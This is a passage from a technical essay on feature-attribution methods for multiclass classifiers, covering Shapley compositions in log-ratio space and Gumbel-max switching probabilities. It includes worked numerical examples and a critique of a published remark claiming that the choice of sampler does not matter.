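- Efficiency: combining all the compositions with $\oplus$ gives the change from the baseline to the prediction.

As listed, these properties do not determine it uniquely. Splitting the total change equally among all features, regardless of their effect, also satisfies them. In the example, X and Y would then both get (0.141, 0.315, 0.545). Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, point out that equal division satisfies the corresponding conditions for single-number payoffs. Shapley's theorem excludes equal division through the dummy axiom. The proof by Noé and colleagues uses such a condition, but their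 theorem does not list it. Adding the condition makes the theorem hold, because Shapley's original result applies to each log-ratio coordinate.

Practitioners sometimes divide all the logits of an overconfident network by a constant to make it less certain. Dividing by 2 is the same as scaling the output with $\alpha = ½$, so by linearity it halves the norm of every feature's composition and leaves the directions unchanged. Linearity also covers ensembles that multiply their members' outputs, but not those that average probabilities. In the earlier example, a feature moved two classifiers from equal probabilities to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), respectively. Averaging the compositions gives (0.39, 0.39, 0.22), while averaging the probabilities gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Franceschi and colleagues chose their condition on ensembles for those that average probabilities.

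### Reading norms, angles and projections

To illustrate the method, Noé and colleagues explained a support vector machine's prediction for one flower in the Iris dataset. The classifier assigned probabilities of 0.01 to setosa, 0.83 to versicolor and 0.16 to virginica. The compositions had norms of 1.27 and 1.02 for the two petal measurements and 0.36 and 0.28 for the two sepal measurements, so the petal measurements contributed most. In the plot, their arrows move the prediction from the baseline into the region where versicolor is the most probable species.

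A norm is easier to interpret when the arrow points directly toward one class and equally away from the others. In that case, with three classes, a feature with a norm of 1.27 multiplies the ratio of that class's probability to each other class's probability by about 4.7, and a feature with a norm of 0.28 multiplies it by about 1.4. The norms of different features add up to the length of the total change only if all the arrows point the same way.

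To describe directions, Noé and colleagues define a class-composition for each class, which is a vector of length 1 that points toward that class and equally away from all the others. With three classes, these vectors are 120 degrees apart. A feature's projection onto a class-composition is the inner product of the two, which equals the feature's norm times the cosine of the angle between them.

| Class | Angle to the feature in the running example | Projection |
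|---|---|---|
| A | 150° | −1.122 |
| B | 90° | 0 |
| C | 30° | +1.122 |

If the arrow is at a right angle to a class's direction, the ratio of that class's probability to the geometric mean of the others stays the same, but the probability itself can change. B happens to keep its probability of 0.3 in the running example. If a feature instead multiplies equal probabilities by (¼, 1, 4), the output becomes (0.048, 0.190, 0.762), and B loses almost half of its probability although the arrow is still perpendicular to B's direction.

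Four classes need a three-dimensional plot, and with more classes a reader can no longer see the whole space. For these cases, users can divide the classes into two groups, divide each group again, and continue until every class stands alone. Each split has one coordinate, called a balance. For groups $R$ and $Q$ with $r$ and $q$ classes, the balance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{rq}{r+q}}\; \log\frac{g(R)}{g(Q)}$$

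where $g$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities in a group. For ten handwritten digits, nine balances describe the whole output, and a user who wants to know why the model chose 4 rather than 9 can pick a tree that separates these two digits in its last split.

A balance compares the geometric means of the groups' probabilities, not their totals. Suppose the probabilities of "terrier", "poodle" and "cat" change from (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.599, 0.001, 0.4). The total for dogs stays at 0.6, but the balance of dogs against cats falls by about 2.05 because the geometric mean of the dog probabilities drops when one breed becomes very unlikely. Readers could easily mistake this for a move towards "cat".

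The choice of splits also affects which comparisons a user sees. Class hierarchies such as the one behind ImageNet often have branches with three or more members, and splitting these into pairs requires arbitrary groupings. Yamada and colleagues construct coordinates that follow a tree with any number of branches. In tests on bacteria and cell types, they repeatedly selected the comparisons most useful for a prediction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between selections ranged from 0.43 to 0.92, compared with at most 0.22 when they split the branches into random pairs. They show how to apply the coordinates to a classifier's logits but leave practical uses in model analysis open. Changing the tree only rotates the axes, so it does not affect a feature's norm or the angles between features.

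### The link to logits

Shapley compositions have a simple relationship to the per-class scores of logits. Yamada and colleagues prove that for a softmax output $p$ with logits $z$,

$$\log\frac{p_k}{g(p)} = z_k - \bar z$$

where $g(p)$ is the geometric mean of all the probabilities and $\bar z$ is the average logit. The left side is the centred log-ratio of class $k$. To return from centred log-ratios to probabilities, one takes exponentials and renormalises, as *Estimators from Convex Geometries of the Simplex* (2026) sets out, and this is the softmax function. Averaging outputs in log-ratio space therefore means averaging the logits and applying the softmax to the result:

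$$v(S) = \operatorname{softmax}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[z(X) \mid x_S] - \mathbb{E}[z(X)]\bigr)$$

When feature $i$ joins, the payoffs are subtracted in Aitchison's sense, which subtracts the logits inside the softmax. Averaging over orders likewise averages the differences inside it. The composition is therefore

$$\phi_i = \operatorname{softmax}\bigl(\phi_i(z_1), \dots, \phi_i(z_D)\bigr)$$

where $\phi_i(z_k)$ is the ordinary Shapley value of the logit of class $k$. A user can compute it by running existing software once per logit, with the same convention for removing features each time. If a classifier has no logits, the logarithms of its probabilities can take their place. In the example with two features, X's Shapley values for the log-probabilities were −1.151, −0.255 and +1.354, and their softmax is (0.064, 0.156, 0.780), as in the table above.

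A shift common to all logits cancels because it changes $\phi_i(z_k)$ by the same amount for every class $k$, and the softmax removes that change. In the running example, the changes (−0.92, 0, +0.92) and (+1.08, +2, +2.92) both give (0.103, 0.256, 0.641). Shapley compositions therefore keep the additivity of logits but are unaffected by the kind of shift that Lerma and Lucas used to change heatmaps without changing any prediction.

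The formula also weakens the objection that per-class explanations ignore the structure of the simplex. Noé and colleagues change the coordinates from probabilities to log-ratios, but they still treat each coordinate separately, as any rule that satisfies Shapley's axioms must, by Biccari and colleagues' theorem. The full list of logit scores, with its average subtracted, contains the same information as the composition. The geometry adds a norm that measures the list as a whole and has a definite meaning, unlike the sum of absolute scores for probabilities.

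The comparison with evidence is exact for a naive Bayes classifier. Its log-probability for a class is a sum of one term for the class and one for each feature, plus a constant common to all classes. A feature's composition is therefore its likelihood under each class, divided by the geometric average of that likelihood over the data and then renormalised. Lemaire and Clérot instead score a feature by comparing one class with all the others combined, which requires assuming that the features are independent within the combined group. This is generally false even if they are independent within every class, because mixing different classes creates correlations. Centred log-ratios don't need this assumption because they compare each class with the geometric mean over all classes.

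### Very small probabilities

The geometry measures ratios, so a tenfold change counts the same at any level of probability. Suppose a feature changes the output from (0.980, 0.019, 0.001) to (0.980, 0.0199, 0.0001). This moves only 0.0009 of probability from C to B, compared with the 0.3 moved in the running example.

| | Running example | Change in a rare class |
|---|---|---|
| Probability moved | 0.3 | 0.0009 |
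| KL divergence | 0.275 | 0.0007 |
| Norm of the composition | 1.296 | 1.90 |

The second change has a KL divergence about 400 times smaller but a larger norm. The composition is about (0.466, 0.488, 0.047), which appears to support A almost as much as B, although A's probability did not change.

This sensitivity is useful when a rare class is serious. Suppose A is a mild infection, C is a deadly one, and a missed case of C does 10,000 units of harm. The feature then reduces the expected harm of sending the patient home from 10 units to 1. A doctor would want to know which symptom made that difference, but an explanation based on changes in probability would rank it near the bottom.

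In many other tasks, people would act the same way if a class had a probability of 0.001 or 0.0001. Ranking features by their norms could then put an irrelevant feature first. The small probabilities may also be wrong. Among 1,000 similar inputs, a probability of 0.001 means one case of C on average and 0.0001 means 0.1, so it is hard to tell from a test set of that size which is correct. A reader can guard against both problems by looking at the change in probability alongside each norm.

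Another distance from the statistics of compositions weights small probabilities differently. *Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement* (2023) divides each part by its average over the data instead of taking logarithms. If the three classes are equally common on average, the change in the running example has a length of 1.27, and the change in the rare class C has a length of only 0.004. If C is also rare on average, it still gets a large weight. Since this distance uses differences between probabilities, an attribution method based on it would go back to per-class scores for probabilities, with extra weight on rare classes.

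### Zeros and opposite changes

Log-ratios are undefined when a probability is zero. A softmax avoids exact zeros, but a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, often gives a class zero probability because no tree votes for it. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues defend the exclusion of zero prior probabilities with Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's advice never to treat a possible hypothesis as certainly false, since under Bayes' rule no later evidence could raise its probability above zero. They add that anyone who has ruled out a hypothesis by logic should remove it from the list. This advice does not help a user who has to explain a forest that outputs zeros.

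The usual remedy replaces each zero with a small positive number, but the choice of number can determine the explanation. Suppose a feature changes a forest's output from (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) to (0.60, 0.40, 0). The norm of the change is 1.89 if 0.001 replaces the zero and 7.53 if 0.000001 does. *Testing for a common subspace in compositional datasets with structural zeros* (2025) does not consider replacement good practice when there are many zeros, or when a part is zero because it cannot occur.

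Coarse outputs cause a milder form of the same problem. *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data* (2026) warns that rounding to whole counts distorts ratios. In a forest of 100 trees, one tree changing its vote from B to C can move the output from (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) to (0.60, 0.38, 0.02). This change has a norm of 0.58, which is larger than the norm for either sepal measurement of the Iris flower.

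Opposite changes still cancel when averaged over the orders in which features join, as they do in per-class scores. For example, a feature that multiplies the probabilities by (0.4, 1, 2.5) when it joins first and by (2.5, 1, 0.4) when it joins second gets a norm of zero.

Even for a single coalition, a composition does not give the probability that the feature changes a label from A to C. Noé and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric approach cannot provide such probabilities. The distributional values of Franceschi and colleagues can, but they require an additional random process.

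## Explaining switches between classes

Franceschi and colleagues measure how often a feature changes a label from A to C by treating a coalition's payoff as a label drawn at random from the model's output. They draw one label with the feature and one without it, using the same random numbers for both, and record which class the label changed from and to. The probabilities of these switches and of no change make up the feature's distributional value. *Explaining Multiclass Classifiers with Categorical Values* (Franceschi, Zor and colleagues, 2023) had introduced the idea a year earlier and applied it to X-ray images of pneumonia.

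### Two classes and shared noise

In the spam filter from the introduction, a suspicious link raises the probability of spam from 0.2 to 0.5 when no other feature is present. We can draw a label by picking a number $\varepsilon$ at random between 0 and 1 and calling the message spam if $\varepsilon$ is no larger than the probability of spam. We use the same $\varepsilon$ with and without the link. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the label is "spam" both times, and if it is 0.8, the label is "legitimate" both times. The link changes the label from "legitimate" to "spam" only if $\varepsilon$ lies between 0.2 and 0.5, which happens with probability 0.3, and it never changes the label in the other direction.

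In general, if a feature changes the probability of a class from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the label

- switches to that class with probability $\max(\pi' - \pi, 0)$,
- switches away from it with probability $\max(\pi - \pi', 0)$,
- stays the same with probability $1 - |\pi' - \pi|$.

The two draws share the same noise, the random number $\varepsilon$, so a feature with no effect never changes the label. If each draw had its own noise, a feature that leaves the probability of spam at 0.5 would appear to change the label half the time, and one that leaves three class probabilities at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) would appear to change it 62 per cent of the time. Franceschi and colleagues also argue that shared noise is appropriate because the model's parameters stay the same and only the input changes. They compare it to fixing a program's random seed. If a model returns only samples, a user can reset the seed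 before each run and count the switches.

The method adds little when there are only two classes and features always push in one direction. Averaged over both orders, the link switches the label to "spam" with probability 0.4, the same as its ordinary Shapley value.

### Switches among several classes

With more classes, it helps to write each label as a vector with a 1 for its own class and a 0 for every other. In the order A, B, C, the label A is (1, 0, 0) and the label C is (0, 0, 1). If the label is A without the feature and C with it, subtracting the first vector from the second gives (−1, 0, +1). If the label stays the same, the difference is (0, 0, 0).

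The difference set contains every result that this subtraction can produce. With $D$ classes there are $D(D-1)$ switches, one for each ordered pair of different classes, and one point for no change, so the set has $D^2 - D + 1$ points. That is 7 points for three classes and 91 for the ten handwritten digits. A feature's marginal contribution to a coalition $S$ is a random point in this set:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}, \varepsilon) - v(S, \varepsilon)$$

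Here $v(S, \varepsilon)$ is the label that the noise $\varepsilon$ produces when only the features in $S$ are in place.

### Drawing labels with Gumbel noise

To draw from several classes, Franceschi and colleagues use a standard technique called the Gumbel-max trick. For each class $k$, draw a number $u_k$ at random between 0 and 1 and convert it to $g_k = -\log(-\log u_k)$, which follows the Gumbel distribution. Add this noise to the logarithm of the class's probability, and return the class with the largest sum:

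$$\text{label} = \arg\max_k \,(\log p_k + g_k)$$

This returns each class with exactly the probability $p_k$. The quantity $t_k = -\log u_k$ is distributed like the waiting time for a random event that occurs once per unit of time on average. The sum for class $k$ is $-\log(t_k / p_k)$, so the class with the largest sum has the smallest $t_k / p_k$. Dividing by $p_k$ turns $t_k$ into the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate $p_k$. The draw therefore picks the class whose event occurs first. Each class comes first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate, which is $p_k$ because the probabilities sum to 1.

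*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) explains that logits can replace the log-probabilities because adding a constant to every sum does not change which is largest. Switching probabilities are therefore unaffected by a constant shift in all the logits, which can distort explanations of a single logit.

The table shows two draws for the running example, with all entries in the order A, B, C.

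| Noise | Sums without the feature | Sums with the feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.67, 0.09, 0.37) | (−0.02, −1.12, −1.24) | (−0.94, −1.12, −0.33) | A to C |
| (0.67, 0.67, −0.19) | (−0.02, −0.53, −1.80) | (−0.94, −0.53, −0.88) | A to B |

In the lower row, the label switches to B even though B's probability is 0.3 with or without the feature. The switch occurs because A's sum drops below B's, and the noise for C is too low for C to overtake B.

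Because the noise stays fixed, a label can switch from one class to another only if the new class's probability is multiplied by a larger factor than the old one's. Oberst and Sontag (2019) call this property counterfactual stability in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. They used Gumbel noise to link outcomes under different treatments, so they could ask whether patients who died under one would have lived under another. With two classes, the property implies the threshold rule for spam. In the running example, the factors are 0.4 for A, 1 for B and 2.5 for C, so labels can move from A to B, from A to C and from B to C, but never in reverse. Other exact samplers can give different switching probabilities for the same two vectors.

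### The formula for switching probabilities

With Gumbel noise, no simulation is necessary. Let $p$ be the probability vector without the feature and $p'$ the vector with it, and number the classes so that the factors $w_k = p'_k / p_k$ run from largest to smallest. In the running example, C is class 1, B is class 2 and A is class 3. A label switches from class $s$ to a class $r$ with a larger factor with probability

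$$p_s\, p'_r \sum_{k=r}^{s-1} c_k$$

and it never switches in the opposite direction. The terms $c_k$ depend on two sums. Let $F_k$ be the total probability of classes 1 to $k$ with the feature, and $G_k$ the total probability of the remaining classes without it. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, Franceschi and colleagues derive

$$c_k = \frac{1}{F_k G_k}\left[\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{w_k G_k}{F_k}\right) - \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{w_{k+1} G_k}{F_k}\right)\right]$$

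which simplifies to

$$c_k = \frac{w_k - w_{k+1}}{(F_k + w_k G_k)(F_k + w_{k+1} G_k)}$$

The running example has two such terms.

| $k$ | $F_k$ | $G_k$ | $w_k$ | $w_{k+1}$ | $c_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.4615 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4615 |

A switch from A to C uses both terms, while a switch between neighbouring classes uses one.

| Result | Calculation | Probability |
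|---|---|---|
| A to C | 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.4615 + 0.4615) | 0.2308 |
| A to B | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4615 | 0.0692 |
| B to C | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4615 | 0.0692 |
| No change | 1 minus the sum of the others | 0.6308 |

The formula follows from the picture of a race. Let $T$ be the winning time without the feature and $T'$ the winning time with it. Suppose that class $s$ wins without the feature and class $r$ wins with it. No class $j$ may beat either winner, so its waiting time $t_j$ must be at least $p_j T$ and at least $p'_j T'$. The requirement $p'_j T'$ is the stricter one exactly when $w_j$ is larger than $T/T'$. If $T/T'$ lies between $w_{k+1}$ and $w_k$, classes 1 to $k$ must therefore satisfy the requirement from $T'$ and the others the one from $T$. The two winning times then have the joint density

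$$p_s\, p'_r\, e^{-F_k T' - G_k T}$$

Integrating this over all pairs of times in the band gives $p_s\, p'_r\, c_k$. The outcome is possible only if $T/T'$ lies between $w_s$ and $w_r$, so only the bands from $r$ to $s-1$ contribute. Franceschi and colleagues reach the same result by expanding a product into $2^{D-2}$ terms and proving that at most $D-1$ of them are non-zero.

Weighting each switch by its probability gives back the change in the output:

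$$0.2308\,(-1, 0, +1) + 0.0692\,(-1, +1, 0) + 0.0692\,(0, -1, +1) = (-0.3, 0, +0.3)$$

Among 100 labels, on average about 23 switch from A to C, 7 from A to B and 7 from B to C. B takes part in the change but has a score of 0 because as many labels enter it as leave it. This pattern lies between the two extreme accounts, which both give the same per-class scores.

When a feature changed the output from (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), the contrast of +0.6 for C over A was misleading. Switching probabilities also help here. Under Gumbel noise, the label switches from A to B with probability 0.525 and from A to C with probability 0.075. It also switches from C to B with probability 0.075, so C's total stays at 0.2.

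### Averaging over coalitions

Switches cannot be averaged over coalitions like ordinary contributions, because the average of two switches is generally not a switch. Halfway between "A to B" and "A to C" lies (−1, ½, ½), which is not in the difference set. Franceschi and colleagues therefore average the probabilities of the switches instead of the switches themselves. If $q_{i,S}(z)$ is the probability that feature $i$ causes the change $z$ when it joins $S$, its distributional value assigns to $z$ the probability

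$$q_i(z) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\; q_{i,S}(z)$$

The weights are Shapley's, so $q_i(z)$ is the probability of seeing the change $z$ after drawing both the noise and the order of the features at random. Methods whose payoffs are random numbers don't face this problem because they can average the random contributions directly, as *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) does with *stochastic Shapley values*.

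In the example with features X and Y, the classifier predicts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with neither feature, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with X, (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) with Y, and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) with both. Applying the formula to each order and averaging gives the following probabilities.

| Result | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.053 | 0.075 |
| A to C | 0.247 | 0.036 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | 0.153 | 0.014 |
| C to A | 0 | 0.011 |
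| C to B | 0 | 0.039 |
| No change | 0.547 | 0.825 |

In the table, Y moves a label into C with probability 0.05 and out of C with the same probability. These effects cancel, so Y's per-class score for C is zero even though Y affects C. They come from different coalitions, since Y lowers C's probability when it joins first and raises it when it joins after X.

With Gumbel noise, a feature that joins a particular coalition can move labels from B to C or from C to B, but not both. If the table gives both switches positive probability, as it does for Y, the direction of the effect must depend on which other features are present. The table does not show which features those are.

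Distributional values therefore show opposite changes that cancel out in ordinary averages, as in the XOR game, where each feature changes the label every time it joins. They also do this in the earlier three-class model, where two features undo each other's effect and both have per-class Shapley values of (0, 0, 0). There, each feature's distributional value assigns a probability of 0.115 each to the switches from A to C and from C to A, and 0.035 to each of the four switches that involve B.

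### Summarising the switches

The simplest summary is the probability that the feature changes the label at all, which Franceschi and colleagues call its overall importance:

$$\iota_i = 1 - q_i(0)$$

This measure is 0.453 for X and 0.175 for Y. Unlike the sum of absolute per-class scores, it has a direct interpretation, and contributions from different coalitions cannot cancel. For a single coalition, it can exceed the amount of probability that has to move. In the running example it is 0.369, although only 0.3 has to move, because some labels leave B while others take their place.

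Like the sum of absolute scores, overall importance treats all classes as equally different. But a user with the full list of switches can ignore those between dog breeds and add up only those from a dog breed to a class that isn't a dog. Neither the KL score nor the sum of absolute scores can be broken down this way once it has been calculated.

The natural summary of a feature's contrasts is its most probable switch, which is A to C for X (probability 0.247) and A to B for Y (0.075). X is the feature most responsible for a move from A to C, because its entry in that row of the table is 0.247 and Y's is 0.036.

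Franceschi and colleagues describe a similar statistic as the most probable result other than no change, but their formula adds up the probabilities of all switches out of each class and takes the largest total. In the running example, that total is 0.3, the probability that a label leaves A, while the most probable single switch has probability 0.231. The total is quicker to compute because it requires only the probability of each class and the probability that the label stays in that class. But it shows only which class labels leave, not which one they join, so it cannot by itself explain why the model favours C over A.

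With two classes, users can also report the variance of the switches, coding a switch to spam as +1, a switch away from it as −1 and no switch as 0. A feature that raises the probability of spam by 0.3 in half of the coalitions and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.3. A feature with no effect has the same mean but a variance of 0. However, a nonzero variance does not show that a feature's effect varies between coalitions, because a feature that always raises the probability by 0.3 has a variance of 0.21, which comes entirely from the random draw of the label. The separate probabilities of switching to spam and away from it are easier to read.

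### Which axioms survive

Franceschi and colleagues prove five properties of distributional values, most of them modelled on Shapley's axioms. One is that the mean of a feature's distributional value is its list of per-class Shapley values. For X, the table gives a mean of (−0.3, −0.1, +0.4), which matches the scores found earlier. This property holds because the average of a random label, written as a vector of zeros and ones, is the probability vector. The average difference between two random labels is therefore the difference between their probability vectors, and averaging that difference over coalitions gives the Shapley values.

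Two of Shapley's axioms carry over almost unchanged. A feature that never changes the payoff gets "no change" with probability 1 because the noise is shared. Two features with the same effect on every coalition get the same switching probabilities because Shapley's weights depend only on the coalition's size.

A weaker form of efficiency still holds. With the noise from the lower row of the earlier table of draws, (0.67, 0.67, −0.19), the label is A with neither feature and B with X, Y or both. The feature added first switches the label from A to B, and the other doesn't change it. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature half a switch, (−½, +½, 0), and the halves add up to the full switch from A to B. The features' averaged contributions add up to the full change in label for any noise, because the labels at intermediate steps cancel.

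This equation does not apply to the switching probabilities, however, because half a switch is not in the difference set. The overall importances of X and Y add up to 0.628, but the probability that the label changes between the prediction with neither feature and the prediction with both is only 0.486. If Y moves a label from A to B and X then moves it from B to C, both features get credit for a switch, although the overall change from A to C is only one switch. Users who want scores that add up to a fixed total have to use the means instead.

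A condition on mixtures of classifiers replaces additivity, but it holds only for an ensemble that picks one of its members at random, not for one that averages their outputs. Suppose again that a feature moves one classifier from equal probabilities to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and another to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). If an ensemble picks one of the two at random and keeps that choice when the feature is added, the label switches from A to B with probability 0.067 and from B to A with the same probability. If the ensemble instead averages the two outputs, the feature moves the prediction to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Applying Gumbel noise to this average gives no switches between A and B, because their probabilities grow by the same factor. Both ensembles output the same probabilities and have the same per-class Shapley values.

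The theorem of Biccari and colleagues shows that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because the probability of a switch between two classes also depends on the other classes. Suppose B in the running example is split into two classes, and the probability of one falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while that of the other rises from 0.1 to 0.2. A and C have the same probabilities as they did without the split, but the probability of a switch from A to C falls from 0.231 to 0.218.

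Franceschi and colleagues show that their values have the five properties, but not that these are the only values that do. Their result therefore supports particular switching probabilities less strongly than Shapley's uniqueness theorem supports the per-class scores.

### Sampled labels and the most probable class

Franceschi and colleagues describe a switching probability as the probability that a feature causes the model's prediction to switch from one class to another. In their definition, the prediction is a label drawn at random from the model's output, though many readers would take it to mean the most probable class. The random label and the most probable class can behave very differently, as the next table shows for Gumbel noise.

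| Without the feature | With the feature | Most probable class | Probability that a sampled label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | Changes from A to C | 0.37 |
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | Stays A | 0.40 |
| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | Changes from A to B | 0.01 |

In the running example, the feature changes a sampled label with probability 0.37, but a user who always takes the most probable class is certain to see the answer change from A to C. In the middle row, a sampled label changes even more often, but the most probable class stays the same.

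Whether sampling is realistic depends on the application. Language models usually generate text by drawing each word at random, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses Gumbel noise to study what a model would have written under other conditions. A diagnostic classifier normally reports its probabilities or its top diagnosis, so the sampling is part of the explanation, not the model. A switch also doesn't describe a change in the patient, since learning a test result does not change which disease the patient has.

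A user who cares only about the top answer can apply the same definitions to it. The payoff is then the most probable class, so only the order of the features is random. In the example with two features, the top class is A with neither feature, B with Y alone, and C with X alone or with both. X switches the answer from A to C if it joins first and from B to C if it joins second, each with probability ½. Y switches it from A to B if it joins first and changes nothing if it joins second. Computing these probabilities doesn't require a sampler, but they don't reflect how confident the model is. In the last row of the table above, a shift of 0.01 would count as a switch with probability 1.

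## Are switching probabilities fixed by the model?

The outputs with and without a feature determine how many labels each class has before and after the change, but not which labels moved where. A coupling supplies this information as a joint distribution for two random outcomes whose separate distributions are already fixed. For the running example, it is a 3×3 table whose rows sum to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and whose columns sum to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. These totals impose five independent conditions on nine entries, leaving four free. With $D$ classes, $(D-1)^2$ entries are free, which is 998,001 for ImageNet.

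Franceschi and colleagues fill in the table by drawing both labels with the same noise. In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021) point out that the table can be filled in this way with any exact sampler, which is a procedure that turns random noise into labels with exactly the right probabilities. Running an exact sampler on two probability vectors with the same noise produces a coupling, and different samplers produce different couplings.

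### Three exact samplers

The simplest sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per class, each as long as the class's probability. It then picks a random point and returns the class whose piece contains it. The order of the pieces affects the switches but not the probabilities.

With the order A, B, C, the pieces end at 0.5, 0.8 and 1 without the feature, and at 0.2, 0.5 and 1 with it. Points between 0.2 and 0.5 change from A to B, points between 0.5 and 0.8 change from B to C, and none change from A to C. With the order A, C, B, the piece for B runs from 0.7 to 1 with or without the feature, and points between 0.2 and 0.5 change from A to C.

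| Sampler | A to B | B to C | A to C | Any change | Mean change (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval, order A, B, C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | (−0.3, 0, +0.3) |
| Interval, order A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | (−0.3, 0, +0.3) |
| Gumbel-max | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.231 | 0.369 | (−0.3, 0, +0.3) |

The mean change is the same in every row because it depends only on the two probability vectors, but the switches differ between rows. In the example with features X and Y, the most probable switch for X was from A to C under Gumbel noise. With the interval in the order A, B, C, X never moves a label from A to C, and its most probable switch is from B to C, with probability 0.4.

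Even the ranking of features can depend on the sampler. Suppose another feature changes the same starting vector, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), to (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). If the sampler orders the classes A, B, C, this feature changes the label with probability 0.40, compared with 0.60 for the feature in the running example. With the order A, C, B, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30, so the ranking reverses.

### The claim that the sampler does not matter

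Franceschi and colleagues state the opposite in Remark 3.4 of their paper. They write that distributional values "do not depend upon the specific choice of the reparameterization function" (their term for a sampler), provided it is exact. The table is a counterexample, since all three samplers are exact.

Their argument takes two exact samplers, $g$ and $h$, and writes the feature's contribution under each as

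$$f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)$$

Here $f(x_S)$ is the random label for coalition $S$. Both samplers lead to the same expression, which is the remark's basis for concluding that the contributions are equal. But exactness guarantees only that $g$ and $h$ give each label the right distribution on its own, and the distribution of a difference also depends on how the two labels vary together. For example, two fair coins glued together so that they always match never differ, while two fair coins tossed separately differ half the time.

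The remark also conflicts with Franceschi and colleagues' own rejection of independent draws, even though such draws fit their definition of an exact sampler. The noise can be a list with a separate random number for every coalition, from which the sampler uses only the number for the current coalition. If the choice of exact sampler made no difference, this sampler would give the same values as Gumbel noise.

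The error does not affect their formula for switching probabilities, which is correct for Gumbel noise, or the result that a distributional value averages to the per-class Shapley values. However, their five properties hold for all three samplers in the table, so these properties give no reason to prefer one.

### The case for Gumbel noise

One argument is that irrelevant features should get a score of zero. This requirement rules out independent draws, which in the running example would change the label with probability 0.71 and even move some labels from C to A. It does not rule out the interval samplers, because any sampler that uses only the noise and the probability vector returns the same label when neither changes.

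Counterfactual stability is a stronger argument. It lets a label switch only to a class whose probability grew by a larger factor. Oberst and Sontag motivate it with four classes whose probabilities change from (0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.20) to (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.50). If the interval follows the order 1, 2, 3, 4, every label in class 2 moves to class 3, which is odd because class 2 kept its probability while class 3 became less likely. The same labels all move to class 4 if classes 3 and 4 are swapped in the order. Gumbel noise never produces a switch like the one from class 2 to class 3, for any pair of vectors, and it doesn't require the classes to be ordered.

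Stability still leaves much open. All three samplers in the table satisfy it for the running example, where it means that no label may leave C or enter A. If $x$ is the probability of a switch from A to C, the column and row totals then determine everything else:

- A to B has probability $0.3 - x$.
- B to C has probability $0.3 - x$.
- Any change has probability $0.6 - x$.

Every $x$ from 0 to 0.3 is possible. The two interval samplers give the ends of this range, and Gumbel noise gives 0.231.

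Oberst and Sontag left open whether another sampler could be stable for every pair of vectors. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, answered that Gumbel-max is not the only such sampler. They treated the entries of the coupling as unknowns, wrote stability as a set of linear constraints and searched the whole space of solutions. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) proves that stability also follows from a stricter condition, counterfactual ordering, so stability does not require assuming Gumbel noise.

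A uniqueness result holds under a further assumption. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* assumes that the sampler adds independent noise from one fixed distribution to every logit and returns the class with the largest sum. With more than two classes, such a sampler reproduces the softmax probabilities only if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this form of sampler in 1927 as a model of human judgement, with normally distributed noise. The paper defends the assumption mainly by precedent and simplicity, and acknowledges that other stable samplers exist. The interval samplers do not have this form, so the theorem does not rule them out.

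### How often Gumbel noise changes a label

A user might want the coupling that changes as few labels as possible, so that every switch reflects a change the model's output requires. A label can stay in class $k$ with probability at most $\min(p_k, p'_k)$, where $p$ is the vector without the feature and $p'$ the vector with it. In the running example, these limits are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, so at most 0.7 of the labels can stay. The remaining 0.3 is the total variation distance between the vectors:

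$$\delta = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k |p'_k - p_k|$$

Some coupling always reaches this minimum, and it is known as a maximal coupling because it maximises agreement between the two labels.

Lorberbom and colleagues prove that Gumbel noise does not always reach it. The probability that both labels are $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j \max\left(\dfrac{p_j}{p_i}, \dfrac{p'_j}{p'_i}\right)}$$

For A and C this gives 0.2 each, which is the maximum possible. For B it gives $1/(5/3 + 1 + 5/3) = 0.231$, although the maximum is 0.3. Total agreement is therefore 0.631 instead of 0.7. With only two classes, Gumbel noise always gives the maximum agreement.

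They also prove that agreement under Gumbel noise is at least half the best possible. The formula gives a slightly stronger guarantee. Each term in the sum is at most $\max(p_j, p'_j)/\min(p_i, p'_i)$, and the larger of the two probabilities, summed over all classes, equals $1 + \delta$. Agreement is therefore at least $(1-\delta)/(1+\delta)$, and the probability of a change is at most

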